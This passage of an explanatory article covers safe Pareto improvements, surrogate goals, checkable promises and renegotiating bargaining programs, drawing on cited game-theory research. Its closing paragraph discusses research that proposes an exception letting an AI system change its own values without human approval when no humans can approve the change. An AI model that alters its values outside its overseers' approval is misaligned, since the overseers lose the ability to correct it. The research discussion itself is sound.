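| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both delegates raise one. That leaves only the four outcomes in the top left. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. Even brilliant strategists may end up at war, because they have no agreed way to decide who should back down.

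The parliaments can instead tell their delegates not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war:

| | Payoffs with armies | Delegates' values without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
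| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same problem as before under different labels, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash is now harmless. For example, in the original game's symmetric equilibrium each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the countries go to war one time in 16. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The change is a *safe Pareto improvement* because neither country is worse off in any of the four cases, so the parliaments don't need to estimate the chance of war.

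The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale and zero point of each player's utility. The second assumption could fail if context matters. For example, a general might be more willing to send a diplomat than to send troops, even if his pay for the corresponding outcomes were the same.

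Each instruction must also apply only if the other country gives the same one. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5. The countries could arrange this with contracts that refer to each other, or with programs that read each other's code. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium with such programs, as long as each player's default result is at least as good as the worst the others could force on it.

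Finding an improvement can be hard. The parties have to match every outcome that might occur by default with one that is at least as good for everyone, and the new game must have the same structure as the old. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that deciding whether this is possible under their two assumptions is *NP-complete*, even with two players. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly in large games. Their upper bound on the number of steps grows as *m* to the power *l*, where *m* is the players' total number of options and *l* is the number left after removing the inferior ones. In the desert game this is 8⁴, or 4,096. With 40 options, of which 20 remain, it is about 10³².

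The task becomes much easier if the parties can replace each bad outcome with any lottery over the available outcomes, because they then only need to check whether some outcome that might occur is off the Pareto frontier. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies a related problem, in which someone has a list of games and some assumptions about how their outcomes correspond. Working out whether one game safely improves on another is hard for arbitrary assumptions, but there is an efficient method for natural ones like the two above.

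### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

Suppose the bakery threatens to skip the café's Saturday delivery, which would cost the café €400 and the bakery its €50 profit. The café could have a program negotiate for it. The program would share the café's preferences, except that it would also rank a purple flag flying over the bakery as slightly worse than losing Saturday's bread. The flag would do the café no harm, and flying it would cost the bakery €45.

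The bakery now has a reason to threaten to fly the flag instead, because that threat works at least as well and costs less to carry out. If the program refuses to pay, the bakery flies the flag and the café still gets its bread. The café is €400 better off than if the bakery had carried out the original threat, and the bakery is €5 better off.

The program should give in to the new threat about as often as the café would have given in to the old one. If it gave in much less often, the bakery would go back to threatening the bread. If it gave in much more often, the café would lose money by adopting the goal. A surrogate goal therefore reduces the damage when resistance fails but, unlike a policy of refusal, doesn't make an agent better at resisting threats.

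The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent can get this effect without acquiring a new desire, as long as it responds to the harmless threat as it would to the real one. Another version is a simulated conflict, in which the parties accept the result of a pretend war. For example, if a country would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a disputed territory by fighting, a lottery could give it the same chance.

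### Promises that others can check

It may be hard to convince the other side that a delegate dislikes a harmless quarrel as much as a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) argue that doing so takes a great deal of insight into how the delegate makes decisions, and seems unattainable when people with a stake in the result decide for themselves. They look instead for promises that anyone can check afterwards from what the parties do.

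In their example, melting ice has opened a sea route between two countries, which dispute part of it. Each country can claim either the disputed part or the full route, including the other's waters, and can do so by sending its navy or just by making an announcement. If both send navies, they fight. By default each claims only the disputed part, because if just one country claimed the full route, it would cause international outrage.

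The countries agree to play a *token game* first. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The result selects a lottery over real actions, which both have promised to carry out:

| What the papers say | Payoffs by default | Average payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
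| First "announcement", second "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 2 plus 0.6 times the old one, so the countries should write down what they would have done anyway. The agreement can produce higher payoffs because controlling the full route is worth more in total than controlling the disputed part. For example, to produce (5, 2), both countries claim the full route, but only one sends its navy. A lottery picks the first country to do so two thirds of the time, which yields 8 for it and −1 for the other, and picks the second country the rest of the time, which reverses the payoffs.

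Nobody has to pretend to dislike anything, so the countries can play this game themselves. But a clash must still be painful, with a payoff of −4, or they would no longer have the same reasons to avoid it. Something such as a court or the loss of their reputation must also still discourage them from breaking the promise.

Sometimes one party can make both better off just by promising not to do something. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe Alice, a lawyer who puts loopholes into contracts, and Bob, who protects himself by insisting on contracts too simple to be very useful. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more complicated contract. In the example, this makes every possible result of the rest of the negotiation worth 1 more to both Alice and Bob, even if they make incompatible demands about the other terms.

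### Agreeing on which improvement to use

Several safe Pareto improvements may be available, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine adding an option to the desert game that would let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully when both sides make unarmed demands. Aliceland prefers this version and Bobbesia prefers the original, so they have a new bargaining problem. A country can avoid this problem by accepting any safe improvement the other proposes that can't be safely improved further. It may not get the version it prefers, but it still avoids the war.

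Each party also needs a reason to take part. An improvement is better for the parties than what they would have done by default, but one of them might do even better with another strategy. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when each party would choose to take part, given its beliefs about what the others will do.

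In their example, two people let programs schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each program can read the other's code, but this alone doesn't prevent failure. If each person thinks the other's program will probably give in to one that always chooses its owner's preferred slot, both submit programs that always do so, and they never meet.

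Each person can keep their stubborn program and add a *renegotiation* clause to it. When the two programs' first choices clash, each program checks whether the other also has such a clause and whether it proposes the same improvement. If so, both switch to that improvement. Otherwise, they stick to their first choices. If both propose slot 3, the two people get (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

The main condition is that nobody expects to be punished for having the clause, meaning that if renegotiation fails, the other program behaves just as it would have towards the stubborn program without it. Adding the clause then can't hurt, and it helps if the two proposals match. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that anyone who is indifferent will add it.

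The proposals might not match, so a better program lists every improvement it would accept and picks one that is on both lists. Its list can depend on what the other program accepts. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar beliefs, nobody loses by listing improvements that raise the other party to the lowest payoff that party gets anywhere on the Pareto frontier. If everyone does this, each party is guaranteed at least its own lowest payoff on the frontier, a result known as the *Pareto meet minimum*.

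In the scheduling example, this guarantees each person 1. In other cases, the guarantee can be worth much less. Suppose Ana and Ben will each pay €3 in legal fees if they fail to divide the €10. The worst result on the frontier for either is €0, when the other takes everything, so the guarantee only saves them the legal fees. It is valuable mainly when failure would be worse for both sides than giving in completely.

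Ana has a reason not to be more generous, because if her list also included better results for Ben, he could remove her favourite results from his own list and still get one of his favourites. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher payoff can be guaranteed under these conditions, even if the programs renegotiate many times. Each side may offer only tiny improvements until the last round because it believes the other will give up almost everything then.

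The argument still has a flaw. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, explains in its 2026 agenda that the published program offers its fallback even to an opponent that bargains harder because of it. Such an opponent has little to lose, so some may well take advantage of the offer. The obvious remedy is to withdraw the fallback from any opponent that does, but the researchers have not yet formally confirmed that this works. They also need to check how far the result depends on the parties committing independently of each other.

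### Will safer conflict lead to higher demands?

People may drive a harder bargain if they lose less by failing to agree. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that if they both demand €6, each will get €3 instead of nothing. If they keep demanding €6 a third of the time, their average payoffs rise from €4 to €4.33. But demanding €6 is now the better choice whenever the other has more than a one-third chance of demanding €4, whereas before that chance had to exceed two thirds. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each demands €6 two thirds of the time. They clash in four games out of nine instead of one, and their average payoffs fall back to €4.

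Higher demands can also do harm outside the agreement. If Ana now demands €6 from everyone two thirds of the time, she will clash twice as often with people who never agreed to make clashes less damaging.

A safe Pareto improvement is supposed to prevent this by having the parties bargain as if failure were as bad as before. The delegates in the desert game bargain this way because they are instructed to value a clash at −3. But a parliament that knows a clash is harmless could appoint a more aggressive delegate, and the other side might never find out why.

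The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that a party might require before it takes part. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other party had refused to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other party would refuse. Suppose an agent chose to demand 60 per cent because it expected the other party to take part, and would otherwise have demanded 50. If it would still demand 60 after a refusal, it meets the first condition but not the second.

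Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, the order in which an agent adopts a surrogate goal and sets its demands matters a great deal. An agent that adopts the goal first has a reason to be careful in its demands, because it will mind if a threat against that goal is carried out. If it instead sets its demands first, knowing that it will adopt the goal later, it can be reckless because it doesn't yet care about the goal.

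Early decisions could also rule out an improvement by accident. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This precaution is sensible, but it would also stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a war that left no humans able to approve it. In its agenda, the Center suggests a narrow exception for that case and plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements later.
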